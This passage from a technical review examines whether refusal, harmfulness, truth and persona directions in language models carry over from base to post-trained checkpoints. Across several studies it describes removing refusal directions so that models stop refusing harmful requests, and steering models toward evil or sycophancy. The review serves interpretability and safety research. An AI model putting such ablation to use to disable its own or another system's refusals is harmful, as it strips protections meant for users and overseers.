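| **Harmless requests**, no intervention | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Base vector added | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| SFT vector added | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
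| Instruct vector added | – | – | 1.00 |

Adding the base model's refusal vector to the Instruct model makes it refuse only 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the Instruct model's own vector. But the same base vector makes the SFT model refuse 85% of them, more than the 59% it produces in the base model itself. Du and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction has limited forward transfer, and they treat the 85% result as abnormal. However, the SFT model is one of only two post-trained Llama models in the test, so its result deserves more weight than that.

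The removal results are harder to interpret. Removing the SFT model's own vector only lowers its score to 0.79, so there was little effect for the base vector to reproduce. The score of 0.99 after removing the base vector is therefore weak evidence of a failure to transfer. In the base model, removing the base vector lowers the score from 0.21 to 0.17, a difference of four responses that could easily be chance. Surprisingly, the SFT vector matters far more in the Instruct model, where removing it cuts refusals to 0.36. The vector evidently captures something that refusal depends on, but the SFT model presumably has other ways to produce a refusal without it.

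Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is prone to refuse and that DPO may have reduced this tendency in the Instruct model, but their comparison can't isolate the effect of DPO because the Instruct model does not descend from the SFT model. The SFT model belongs to the *Tülu 3* line. Meta made the Instruct model separately by fine-tuning its own pretrained model and then applying DPO, repeating the process over several rounds with its own data (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The two models share a base and little else, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.08 could come from the SFT data, the chat template, DPO or something else. Preference optimisation may well affect refusal, and Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, find that the choice of training method changes how models compute it. Du and colleagues also did not test a random vector of the same length,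 which would have shown whether adding almost any vector of that length makes the SFT model refuse.

They repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The next table shows all the scores converted to steering transfer, with the base vector as the old direction.

| Trained model | Adding the vector (harmless requests) | Removing the vector (harmful requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu SFT | 0.85 | 0, but the model's own vector has little effect |
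| Llama 3.1 8B, Instruct | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Instruct | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Chat | 0.37 | 0.89 |

Removing the base vector from Qwen's chat model cut its refusals of harmful requests from 0.85 to 0.13, nearly as far as removing the chat model's own vector did (0.04), although Du and colleagues count Qwen among the failures. So forward transfer clearly fails in two of the four trained models. In the Qwen and SFT models, it works for one operation but falls short or is largely untested for the other.

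### Refusal before post-training

Safety training seems to repurpose a representation for refusal that the base model already has. Arditi and colleagues inferred this in an appendix, where they compared the refusal directions of four chat models with activations from the corresponding base models. The base models' activations had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction on harmful instructions and a low one on harmless instructions, much as the chat models' activations did.

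This can happen even if the base and chat directions have a low cosine similarity, provided that the activations for harmful and harmless prompts are far enough apart. Arditi and colleagues also used a direction from the chat model to probe the base model, whereas Du and colleagues mostly used directions from the base model to steer the post-trained one. And Arditi and colleagues read the activations at a line break right after the instruction, with no marker for the start of a reply. A base model is unlikely to represent an upcoming refusal there, so the direction was probably picking up the harmful content of the request.

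Arditi and colleagues assumed that base models do not refuse harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, using Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while the corresponding chat models refused 90% and 3%.

Kissane and colleagues then steered the base models with refusal vectors from both the base and the chat checkpoints. In Qwen and Gemma, adding a vector raised the refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88%, and removing the refusal direction cut it to almost zero. They concluded that chat training strengthens a mechanism that these two base models already use.

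Du and colleagues tested the same two families, including Gemma, whose chat vector steers the base model well but whose base vector barely steers the chat model. The two studies therefore agree more than their main findings appear to, since Kissane and colleagues mainly found transfer from chat to base, while Du and colleagues found a lack of transfer from base to chat. Steering strength may also explain part of the difference, because Kissane and colleagues tuned the size of the vectors they added and Du and colleagues did not.

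In LLaMA 1, by contrast, the base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but removing the refusal direction did not stop the refusals. In Vicuna, the chat model built on LLaMA 1, removing Vicuna's own direction stopped refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not. The base model's direction also often produced what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which the model says it does not understand the request or is unable to help. A score based on opening phrases counts these the same as principled refusals. Du and colleagues' list of phrases includes "I don't" and "I'm not able to", so some of the 21% counted in base Llama 3.1 may be incompetent refusals.

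Meta trained LLaMA 1 on data from before the release of ChatGPT, while the pretraining data for Qwen and Gemma may include chatbot transcripts that contain refusals. This could explain why refusal directions carry over between base and chat models for Qwen and Gemma but not for LLaMA 1, though Kissane and colleagues note that LLaMA 1 is also less capable. Refusals in pretraining data probably also come from other web text, where phrases such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" are common.

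Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked for the neurons behind refusal in base models. On one set of harmful questions, base Llama 3 8B refused 48%, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 35% and Mistral 7B refused 16%. In each model, switching off a particular set of MLP neurons, under 1% of the total, almost eliminated refusals. Switching off equally many random neurons reduced refusals far less. With only the selected MLP neurons active, the models refused every harmful question, but this is weaker evidence because the search had optimised the set to produce refusals.

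When they repeated the search from scratch on a single checkpoint, the sets of neurons they found overlapped by only 26% on average. Different components can evidently support the same behaviour, so finding different ones before and after training does not show that training replaced anything. The same might be true of directions.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A possible explanation for these results is that base models already represent whether a request is harmful, and post-training ties this to refusing. Researchers usually find a refusal direction by contrasting harmful with harmless requests. This contrast would mainly capture harmfulness in a base model, which answers most requests of both kinds, but a mixture of harmfulness and refusal in a chat model, which refuses nearly all the harmful ones.

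Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that a model's representation of harmfulness can differ from its representation of refusal. They studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 chat models at two token positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the chat template that follows it. When a model wrongly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, its activations at the end of the instruction mostly grouped with those for other requests of the same harmfulness. At the end of the template, they grouped with those for requests that got the same response.

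Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2 the cosine between them averaged about 0.1. Adding either vector can make a model refuse harmless requests, so they used a different test to distinguish the two. After each harmless instruction they asked whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to change whether the model classifies the request as harmful, while the refusal direction seems mainly to make a negative reply more likely.

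Training can also change whether a model refuses without much affecting its representations of harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their activations still marked those requests as harmful about as strongly as before, and the refusal representation barely changed either. The fine-tuning seems to have disconnected these representations from the models' behaviour.

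How well does this explain the results of Du and colleagues? Let $h$ be the shift in the average activation that harmful content produces, and $r$ the further shift when the model is about to refuse. If $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, the difference in means is

$$d = h + (p^{+} - p^{-})\,r$$

For a chat model that refuses nearly all harmful requests, $d \approx h + r$, while for a base model that seldom refuses, $d$ is mostly $h$. Removing the base vector from the chat model takes out $h$ and leaves $r$, so the model should keep refusing, as Llama Instruct and Gemma did. If $r$ is the larger part of the chat vector, removing that vector from the base model takes out most of $r$, so the base model's occasional refusals should stop, as they did in Qwen and Gemma.

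If post-training ties harmfulness to refusal, adding a base model's harmfulness vector to a chat model should cause refusals. It does in the SFT model, with a score of 0.85, but not in the Instruct model, with a score of 0.08. Zhao and colleagues also found that the effect varied between models. Their harmfulness vector made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests when added at the best layer, but it was much less effective than the refusal vector in Llama 2 and Qwen 2. The best layer for Llama 3 was the ninth. Du and colleagues added their vector at the eleventh, which may have been too late to affect whether the Instruct model refused. The Instruct model may also have come to encode harmfulness along a different direction from the base model.

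A later result makes the second possibility more plausible. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five families of chat models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model that Du and colleagues used. The separation was clear only in the late layers, about 20 to 28. The two directions were most alike around layer 12, almost exactly where Du and colleagues took their vectors. If the base model's harmfulness direction had passed unchanged into the Instruct model, it should have been fairly similar to the refusal direction at that depth, but Du and colleagues found a very low cosine. So either training changed the harmfulness direction too, or something about the measurement lowered the cosine.

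Zhao and colleagues and Chua and colleagues studied only chat models, so none of this work directly tests the claim about base models. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) argues that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, on the grounds that simple classifiers can separate harmful from normal inputs almost perfectly in the early layers. But those classifiers could be relying on differences in vocabulary and topic between harmful and harmless prompts. A proper test would track harmfulness and refusal separately from a base model through each stage of its training, which the open OLMo 3 checkpoints allow.

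### Rare refusals, prompt formats and token positions

The base model's refusals may simply be too rare to yield a good refusal direction. The formula for $d$ gives an idea of how much this could matter. For base Llama 3.1 the refusal rates differ by 0.20, and for the Instruct model by 0.98. Suppose training changed neither $h$ nor $r$, only how often the model refuses. If $h$ and $r$ are at right angles and $k$ is the length of $r$ divided by that of $h$, the angle $\theta$ between the two models' directions satisfies

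$$\tan\theta = \frac{(0.98 - 0.20)\,k}{1 + 0.98 \times 0.20\,k^{2}}$$

The right-hand side peaks at 0.88, when $k$ is about 2.3, so the angle is at most about 41 degrees. On these assumptions, rare refusals can't lower the cosine below about 0.75. If the base model had no refusal component at that position, the cosine would be $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.98^{2}k^{2}}$, or about 0.32 for $k = 3$. A very low cosine therefore means that training changed the vectors themselves or that the two measurements differed in some other way.

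The truthfulness and refusal tests differed most obviously in their prompts. In the truthfulness tests, every checkpoint received the same kind of plain text. In the refusal tests, each trained model received its official chat template, and each base model received a template that Du and colleagues had written for it. Braun's finding that format alone can change a vector's direction seems to hold for truth too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared truth directions from five prompt templates within the same model. Directions from prompts with an explicit instruction mostly had low cosine similarity to the direction from bare statements, but were similar to one another regardless of wording. If Du and colleagues had changed the format between checkpoints in the truthfulness tests, the truth direction might also have appeared not to survive.

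The prompt format also affects how often a base model refuses. In a test reported in the comments on the post by Kissane and colleagues, Pythia 12B, a base model with openly documented training data, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare question-and-answer format. With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, often incompetently.

The chosen vector came from layer 11 in all three Llama models, but the token position also differed. It was the fourth-last token in the base model, the second-last in the SFT model and the last in the Instruct model. In the base template, only a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon follow the request. If each of these is one token, the fourth-last token is the end of the request itself, where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness, while the last token of the Instruct template is where they found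 refusal. The low cosine could then be partly due to comparing two different concepts. The choice of vector was also weakly supported in the base model, because removing even the best candidate had hardly any effect.

The Qwen results partly support these explanations. Qwen's base and chat vectors came from the same layer and position, its base template was close to its chat template, and its base vector transferred best when removed. But Gemma's vectors hardly transferred at all, even though they also came from matching layers and positions and the template was only slightly altered. Differences in format and position therefore can't fully explain why some vectors fail to transfer.

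Even with the format fixed, an ordinary cosine can mislead. Ying and colleagues predicted how well a truth probe from one dataset would work on another within a single model. The plain cosine between the two datasets' probes explained 56% of the variation in AUROC. A weighted version explained 98%:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

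Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, so the measure gives little weight to dimensions in which activations hardly vary. Most of the thousands of dimensions are like that, and noise in them lowers the plain cosine. Du and colleagues report only the plain cosine.

Finally, model families may differ. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) measured the cosine between base and instruction-tuned models' vectors for a different concept, the use of analogies. Even for the most favourable pair of layers, the cosine stayed below 0.66 in Gemma, whereas it exceeded 0.93 in Qwen. Refusal also transferred better in Qwen than in Gemma in the tests by Du and colleagues, which suggests that some of what looks like a property of refusal may be a property of how each developer trains its models. Du and colleagues report both concepts only for Llama 3.1, so their contrast between truth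 and refusal rests on a single base model.

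## What happens to a direction at each stage of an openly released training pipeline?

Du and colleagues compared an SFT model with an Instruct model that was not trained from it, so they could not tell what each training stage had done. In the OLMo releases, every post-trained checkpoint was trained from a known earlier one. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used these releases in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* to follow four character traits through the training of OLMo 3 7B. The traits were evil (wanting to harm or manipulate people), sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. They studied 17 pretraining checkpoints, the SFT and DPO models, and the final Instruct model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

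### Extracting a character trait from a base model

Earlier researchers found directions for such traits in chat models and called them persona vectors. They used a system prompt to tell the model to be evil, then to be harmless, and compared the activations. Base models are not trained on system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues had the base models write about someone else instead.

1. Write five pairs of descriptions of a man called Alex, one showing the trait and one its opposite. Combine them with 20 openings, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", and let the model continue the text.
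2. Have a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, score every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Keep only coherent continuations that fit the description.
3. Average the residual stream over the generated tokens and take the difference in means between the two kinds of description.

To steer with the result, they first scale it to the model that they are steering:

$$x' = x + c\,\mu\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

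Here $\mu$ is the average length of that model's activations at the chosen layer. With $c = 0.5$, the value they used for most traits, the push is half that length. Activation lengths in OLMo 3 changed a great deal during pretraining, so a push of fixed length would have been strong at one checkpoint and weak at another. The scaling also avoids a problem in the truthfulness tests by Du and colleagues, where some vectors may have steered better only because they were longer.

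The steering effect is the average trait score with steering minus the average without it, over 20 new situations with ten continuations each. Two people checked the judge on pairs of texts, one it had scored below 20 and one above 70, and agreed with it 91% of the time. The check provides little evidence of how reliable the judge is when scores are closer.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested two kinds of control vector at the same layer and strength. The first was a random vector. For the second, they randomly flipped the labels of the continuations and recomputed the difference in means, which keeps the general properties of the activations but removes the link to the trait. Neither kind changed the trait scores much, and the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large.

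### Early vectors in the finished model

The method first worked at 12.6 billion tokens, within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model's continuations were incoherent or failed to show the trait, so the vectors may have existed earlier without being extractable. At 12.6 billion tokens, the vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness raised the same checkpoint's scores by 10, 12 and 17 points. Humour took longer, and even the final base model's humour vector added only 5 points.

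These early vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of more than 70 degrees. That similarity is still far above chance, and changing the prompt format alone can rotate a vector almost as far. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil vector from the final base model using descriptions, dialogues and short stories separately, the cosines between the three versions were all below 0.5, although each version steered the model towards evil. Replacing the judge with a different model left the cosine at 0.93 or more.

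They conclude that vectors from very early in pretraining still steer the fully post-trained model. The table shows how far each vector raised the Instruct model's trait score.

| Trait | Earliest base vector | Final base vector | Instruct model's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.1 | 11.3 | 19.4 |
| Sycophancy | 4.7 | 7.1 | 20.1 |
| Impoliteness | 0.8 (not significant) | 9.6 | 20.6 (different layer and strength) |
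| Humour | 0.2 (not significant) | 1.2 | 8.6 |

For the earliest vectors, the conclusion holds in practice only for sycophancy. The evil vector raised the score by a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale, which is too small to matter. The rise is still statistically significant, presumably because the unsteered model almost never sounds evil, so any consistent increase is detectable. Evil vectors extracted during the first half of pretraining added at most about 5 points to the Instruct model's score, and impoliteness vectors from before about the halfway point had no significant effect on it.

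The early vector for evil had under 1% of the final base vector's effect, and the one for sycophancy had 66%, so a cosine of 0.3 does not imply about 30% of the effect. Sycophancy's vector also moved the least during pretraining.

The final base vectors do better. Dividing their effects by those of the Instruct model's own vectors gives a steering transfer of 0.58 for evil, 0.35 for sycophancy and 0.13 for humour. Impoliteness is left out because its two vectors were tested under different conditions. All three ratios fall between those for Llama 3.1's Instruct model, which were about 1 for truthfulness and 0.08 for refusal. Some of the loss may come from the prompts rather than from training, because the base vectors come from stories about Alex, while the Instruct model's own vectors probably come from chat answers.

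Vectors from different checkpoints also describe slightly different versions of the same trait, even though they share a label. Another judge model sorted the evil continuations by motive, and sadism (harm done for pleasure) became more common early in pretraining. In the sycophantic continuations, indirectness (failing to address a problematic view) became steadily rarer.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on 15 checkpoints of Apertus 8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Usable vectors already existed at its first public checkpoint, 210 billion tokens (1.4%) into pretraining. Sycophancy and impoliteness vectors began to steer the Apertus Instruct model reliably about a fifth of the way through pretraining, and those from the last checkpoint added 30 and 29 points respectively. No evil vector added more than about 9 points, even though the researchers applied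 the early ones at twice the strength of the late ones. So in both model families, vectors could steer their own checkpoints much earlier in pretraining than they could have much effect on the finished model.

### Where the traits weaken

With its own vector for a trait, each checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B showed the following steering effects.

| Trait | Final base model | SFT | DPO | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
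| Evil | 16.5 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Sycophancy | 16.2 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Impoliteness | 38.1 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| Humour | 5.3 | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues infer that post-training mostly strengthens or weakens the traits without replacing their directions, and that most of the weakening happens during DPO. From SFT to DPO, the effect fell by 47% for evil, 37% for sycophancy and 53% for humour. Reinforcement learning then changed each effect by 6 points or less, raising some and lowering others.

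The pattern was different for impoliteness. SFT almost removed the effect, possibly because the model had learned to imitate polite answers, and DPO restored about half of it. DPO therefore does not suppress all character traits.

The base column is hard to compare with the others, because the base model continued stories about Alex while the post-trained models answered in chat format. The researchers think the rise in three traits at SFT mainly reflects easier extraction from a model that follows instructions. An extraction effect might also explain some of the fall at DPO. But at least part of that fall must come from how the models respond to the vectors, because the researchers report the same concentration of suppression at DPO when they apply the base model's vectors to all three post-trained models.

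Each figure also comes from a single extraction, and the effects vary a lot between neighbouring checkpoints. The sycophancy effect dropped from 36.2 at 6.03 trillion tokens of pretraining to 16.2 at 6.08 trillion, which is a larger change than a fall of 15 points at DPO. The evidence is better for evil. Its effect stayed between 9 and 20 at every usable pretraining checkpoint, so the value of 32.3 after SFT stands out, as does the return to 17.2 after DPO. The results for Apertus don't resolve this because the researchers tested only one post-trained version. That version also had preference training, yet it showed less suppression than OLMo 3 for every trait except evil.

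### A sharp turn at supervised fine-tuning

The biggest change in OLMo 3 7B comes earlier when measured by how far a direction turns rather than how strongly it steers. In an exploratory report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace traced harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints, from random initial weights to the Instruct model. They computed these directions at layer 15 as the difference in mean activations between ordinary instructions and harmful prompts in seven categories, including violence, financial crime and violations of privacy.

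The cosine similarities between directions from different checkpoints formed three blocks: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training. Directions were similar within a block and much less so across blocks. The largest single change came between the base model and the SFT model, and the SFT, DPO and Instruct directions clustered tightly. This is compatible with a drop in the effect of steering with the evil direction at DPO, since a model's response to a direction can weaken even when the direction barely changes.

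Maruyama and Pace favour the explanation that the whole activation space moved at SFT, rather than harmfulness itself, because all seven categories changed in almost the same way at the same points and mostly kept their positions relative to one another. But some of that agreement is inevitable, because the harmless prompts always come from the same dataset, Alpaca. If SFT changed only how the model represents ordinary instructions, all seven directions would still turn together. Fitting a linear map between the two checkpoints on unrelated text would help to separate these possibilities, but the report leaves that as an open question. SFT also had some category-specific effects, moving the directions for privacy and hate speech closer to a general harmfulness direction computed from all seven categories.

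Maruyama and Pace did not know how many training steps separated the base and SFT models. A long stage can move a direction further than a short one, so the size of the turn does not show that SFT is unusually disruptive as a method.

In the same study, a fresh direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9 even when the model's weights were random, so high decodability does not by itself show that a model has learned about harm. The separation is possible because an untrained model already assigns a different vector to each token, and harmful prompts contain words that are rare in ordinary instructions. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. For violence and privacy it stayed near its maximum even in the untrained model, so the rewriting had evidently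 left other differences between the harmful and harmless prompts.

A stricter test paired harmful prompts with harmless versions that had the same sentence structure. On these pairs, the untrained model scored near chance, and the AUROC rose over training roughly as expected. When the harmless versions also differed in phrasing and structure, high scores reappeared early in training. A high AUROC at every stage of a pipeline may therefore mean only that the prompts are easy to tell apart by their wording.

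Maruyama and Pace also applied directions from earlier checkpoints to later ones. Directions from the first 10,000 training steps classified well throughout pretraining but did worse after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 onward, roughly 5% of the way through pretraining, worked well on both later base checkpoints and post-trained ones. They still worked as probes despite the rotation at SFT, which can happen when the gap between classes is wide. However, these tests used the original prompts, so clues in the wording probably helped.

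The same directions lost more when used as steering vectors. The unsteered Instruct model refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from pretraining checkpoints at or after step 100,000 raised that rate modestly and predictably, while those from any post-trained checkpoint raised it much more. Steering the other way lowered refusals only slightly, whichever checkpoint the direction came from. The base model's refusal vector showed a similar loss in Llama's Instruct model, though refusal is only an indirect measure of harmfulness.

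### Why DPO weakens some vectors and strengthens others

For one kind of vector, DPO seems to have the opposite effect. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. To build one, they took short instructions that the model followed correctly and averaged the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) at the last token. They then ran the model on prompts with irrelevant text in place of the instruction and substituted one head's average at a time, to see which heads most raised the probability of the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the top 20 heads:

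$$v = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top 20}} \bar{a}_h$$

To test the vector, they added it about a third of the way through the model while the model processed a bare question, such as "Egypt" with a space for the answer. If the vector works, the model answers "Cairo" without any instruction.

Over about 50 tasks in OLMo 2 7B, these vectors worked better after SFT than in the base model, and better still after DPO. The final reinforcement learning stage made little difference. A single added vector became a better substitute for an instruction, and a general gain in ability can't explain this. With good instructions in the prompt, accuracy was 82% in the base model and 83–84% after each later stage. With neither an instruction nor a vector, it was 14–17% at all four stages.

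The results for honesty look more like those for evil. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) used a small adapter, a set of adjustable changes to the model's weight matrices, to make answers more honest at one setting and less honest at the other. Clark trained a new adapter for each OLMo 3 7B checkpoint on 800 pairs of sentences that differed mainly in the words "honest" and "dishonest", then tested it on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas.

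The score, called Steering F1, counts answers that flip in the intended direction, subtracts those that flip the wrong way, and penalises changes on unrelated questions, such as one about a favourite colour. The method scored 31.2 on the much smaller Gemma 3 1B.

| Branch of OLMo 3 7B | SFT | DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct: Steering F1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Instruct: honesty answers that changed | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
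| Think: Steering F1 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Think: honesty answers that changed | 9.6% | 3.6% | 14.5% |

The base model scored 0.0, and steerability fell at DPO in both branches. But the scores are tiny, as Clark acknowledges, and elsewhere in the study scores typically varied by 5 to 7 points between training runs that differed only in random seed. A newly trained adapter also shows only whether this method could find some way to steer the new checkpoint, not whether an older direction survived.

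Steering results differ between character traits and instructions. Steering can become more or less effective because the vector changed or because the model responds to it differently, and the two studies probably each measured one of these effects. For the traits, the same base vectors had less effect after DPO, so the model's response had changed.

For instructions, most of the improvement seems to come from better vectors. When Davidson and colleagues added the final OLMo 2 model's vectors to the base model, its accuracy came close to the final model's accuracy with them. The base model could already use a good task vector, and post-training mainly made it possible to extract one. This comparison covers all the post-training stages together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, but it means we can explain the improvement without assuming that DPO made the model more responsive to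 steering in general.

Steering can have less effect on a model's answers after training even if the direction is unchanged. Suppose the probability of an evil answer is $\sigma(a + s)$, where $a$ is the model's baseline tendency and $s$ is the push from steering. With $a = -3$, a push of 3 raises the probability from 5% to 50%. If training lowers $a$ to −5, the same push raises it only from 1% to 12%. The increase is about three quarters smaller, although the push still adds 3 to the log-odds. Testing several steering strengths at each checkpoint would show whether a stronger push restores the effect.

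This could explain the results for evil and sycophancy, which preference data are likely to discourage. For instruction following, training on the preferred answers pushes the model in the same direction as the vector. Humour fits this explanation less well, since it also fell at DPO and annotators or judge models have no obvious reason to penalise it so much.

Differences between the studies may matter too. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 used different preference data. Davidson and colleagues added function vectors at their natural length, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled theirs to the model's activations. For some models, adding the same function vector twice helped about as much as combining it with another useful vector, so strength alone can affect the result. If the vectors in the DPO model were longer relative to its activations, they could have worked better without pointing in a better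 direction.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning, the last stage, had little effect in the results for character traits, harmfulness and instructions. That may be partly because SFT and DPO had already changed the model. Clark found one possible exception in the Think branch, where steerability for honesty rose from 1.2 to 6.4 during reinforcement learning, while in the Instruct branch it fell from 0.6 to 0.3. According to Clark, reinforcement learning in Think rewards correct answers, while in Instruct it rewards answers that people prefer and refusals of harmful requests. Clark suggests that training on reasoning leaves the model's internal structure more flexible. The numbers are consistent with that, but a gain of 5 points could also come from the choice of random seed.

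Reinforcement learning does leave a clear mark on the overall shape of the activations. Li and colleagues measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use. They collected the last layer's activation at the final token of many texts and computed the share of the total variance, $p_i$, that lies along each principal axis. The effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If four axes each hold a quarter of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one holds 70% and the other three 10% each, it is about 2.6.

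In Tülu 3.1 8B, the effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. Li and colleagues connect the rise under DPO to its loss, which has the same form as contrastive losses used to train image models. Those losses train a model to distinguish matching examples from non-matching ones, and earlier work found that they also spread activations over more dimensions.

The effective rank fell under RLVR and the model's answers became less varied, though the link is only a correlation. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR solved more than its DPO parent when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. RLVR apparently made the model better at finding solutions it already tended to produce, while making some rarer ones harder to reach.

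A lower effective rank doesn't imply that concept directions have moved or disappeared. Li and colleagues measured the last layer, whereas the studies of traits, harmfulness and instructions all used layers in the first two thirds of the model. The axes with the most variance, which strongly influence the effective rank, may also matter little for what the model knows. Removing the top ten from the activations of OLMo 2 7B reduced accuracy on science questions from 97.0% to 96.6%, while keeping only those ten reduced it to 15.5%. RLVR could therefore redistribute much of the variance among the largest axes and barely change the direction for a particular concept.

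## Does preference optimisation change directions differently from imitation?

In the OLMo pipelines, DPO always follows SFT, so a change at the DPO stage could come from the method, its data or its place in the order. Training separate copies of one base model by different methods rules out order as the cause. Nguyen and colleagues did this for refusal with the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. They trained one copy of each by ordinary SFT, one by SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is harmful ("reasoning SFT"), and one by ORPO, a preference method. In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the reasoning SFT direction.

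### What ORPO trains

Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) in 2024. Like DPO, it learns from pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, but it has no reference model. For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(y)}$$

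where $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens. The first term is the SFT loss on the preferred answer. The second rewards the model for giving the preferred answer higher odds than the rejected one, and Nguyen and colleagues gave it a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$.

At that weight, ORPO is mostly imitation. If $p(y_w)$ is 0.5 and $p(y_l)$ is 0.4, the gradient of the loss has magnitude 1.08 with respect to $\log p(y_w)$, which training raises, and 0.07 with respect to $\log p(y_l)$, which training lowers. The ratio is about 16 to 1, whereas in DPO the two magnitudes are always equal. We should therefore expect some resemblance between the results of SFT and ORPO from the formula alone.

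### Refusal directions after the three methods

Nguyen and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Each method turned the direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The SFT and ORPO directions were the closest pair in all three models. If the closest pair were random in each model, the same pair would be closest in all three one time in nine, so the pattern is suggestive but could be chance.

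In Gemma, all three directions partly reconverged in layers 13–21, after which the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen, only the SFT and ORPO directions reconverged in the middle layers. The directions reconverged least in Llama.

To check how stable each direction was, Nguyen and colleagues recomputed it 64 times on resampled prompts. The resulting cosines stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where they were 0.7–0.8. These figures describe the error in each direction separately and are not intervals for the cosine between two methods. They do give a rough noise ceiling. Suppose a resampled direction has cosine $c$ with the original, and resampling adds about as much noise as the original sample already contained. Two estimates of an unchanged direction, made from separate prompts, would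 then have a cosine of about

$$2 - \frac{1}{c^2}$$

The formula gives a ceiling of 0.77 for $c = 0.9$ and 0.96 for $c = 0.98$, so Gemma's 0.72–0.8 could be close to the ceiling or well below it, depending on how far above 0.9 its stability was. The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because all checkpoints were run on the same prompts and so shared some of the error. For $c = 0.8$ the formula gives only 0.44, so a low cosine between methods in Qwen's early and middle layers is weak evidence of a real difference. Resampling prompts also doesn't measure how far apart two SFT runs with different random seeds would end up.

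The length of the refusal direction, divided by the average length of the activations at the same layer, followed a similar pattern. In Llama and Qwen it peaked under both SFT and ORPO, in layers 22–27 and 22–30 respectively, and then declined. Under reasoning SFT it rose gradually without a sharp peak. In Gemma, however, the ORPO direction became unusually long in the late layers. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that ORPO's lack of a constraint interacts with Gemma's internal geometry, but they call this an assumption.

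Training methods that produced similar directions did not produce similar behaviour. On harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training, Gemma complied 44.2% of the time after SFT, 38.6% after reasoning SFT and 3.4% after ORPO. SFT was much closer to reasoning SFT than to ORPO in compliance rate, even though its direction was closer to ORPO's.

The methods also had no consistent effect on steerability. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after Nguyen and colleagues steered each checkpoint towards refusal with its own vector, at the highest strength they tried.

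| Base model | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
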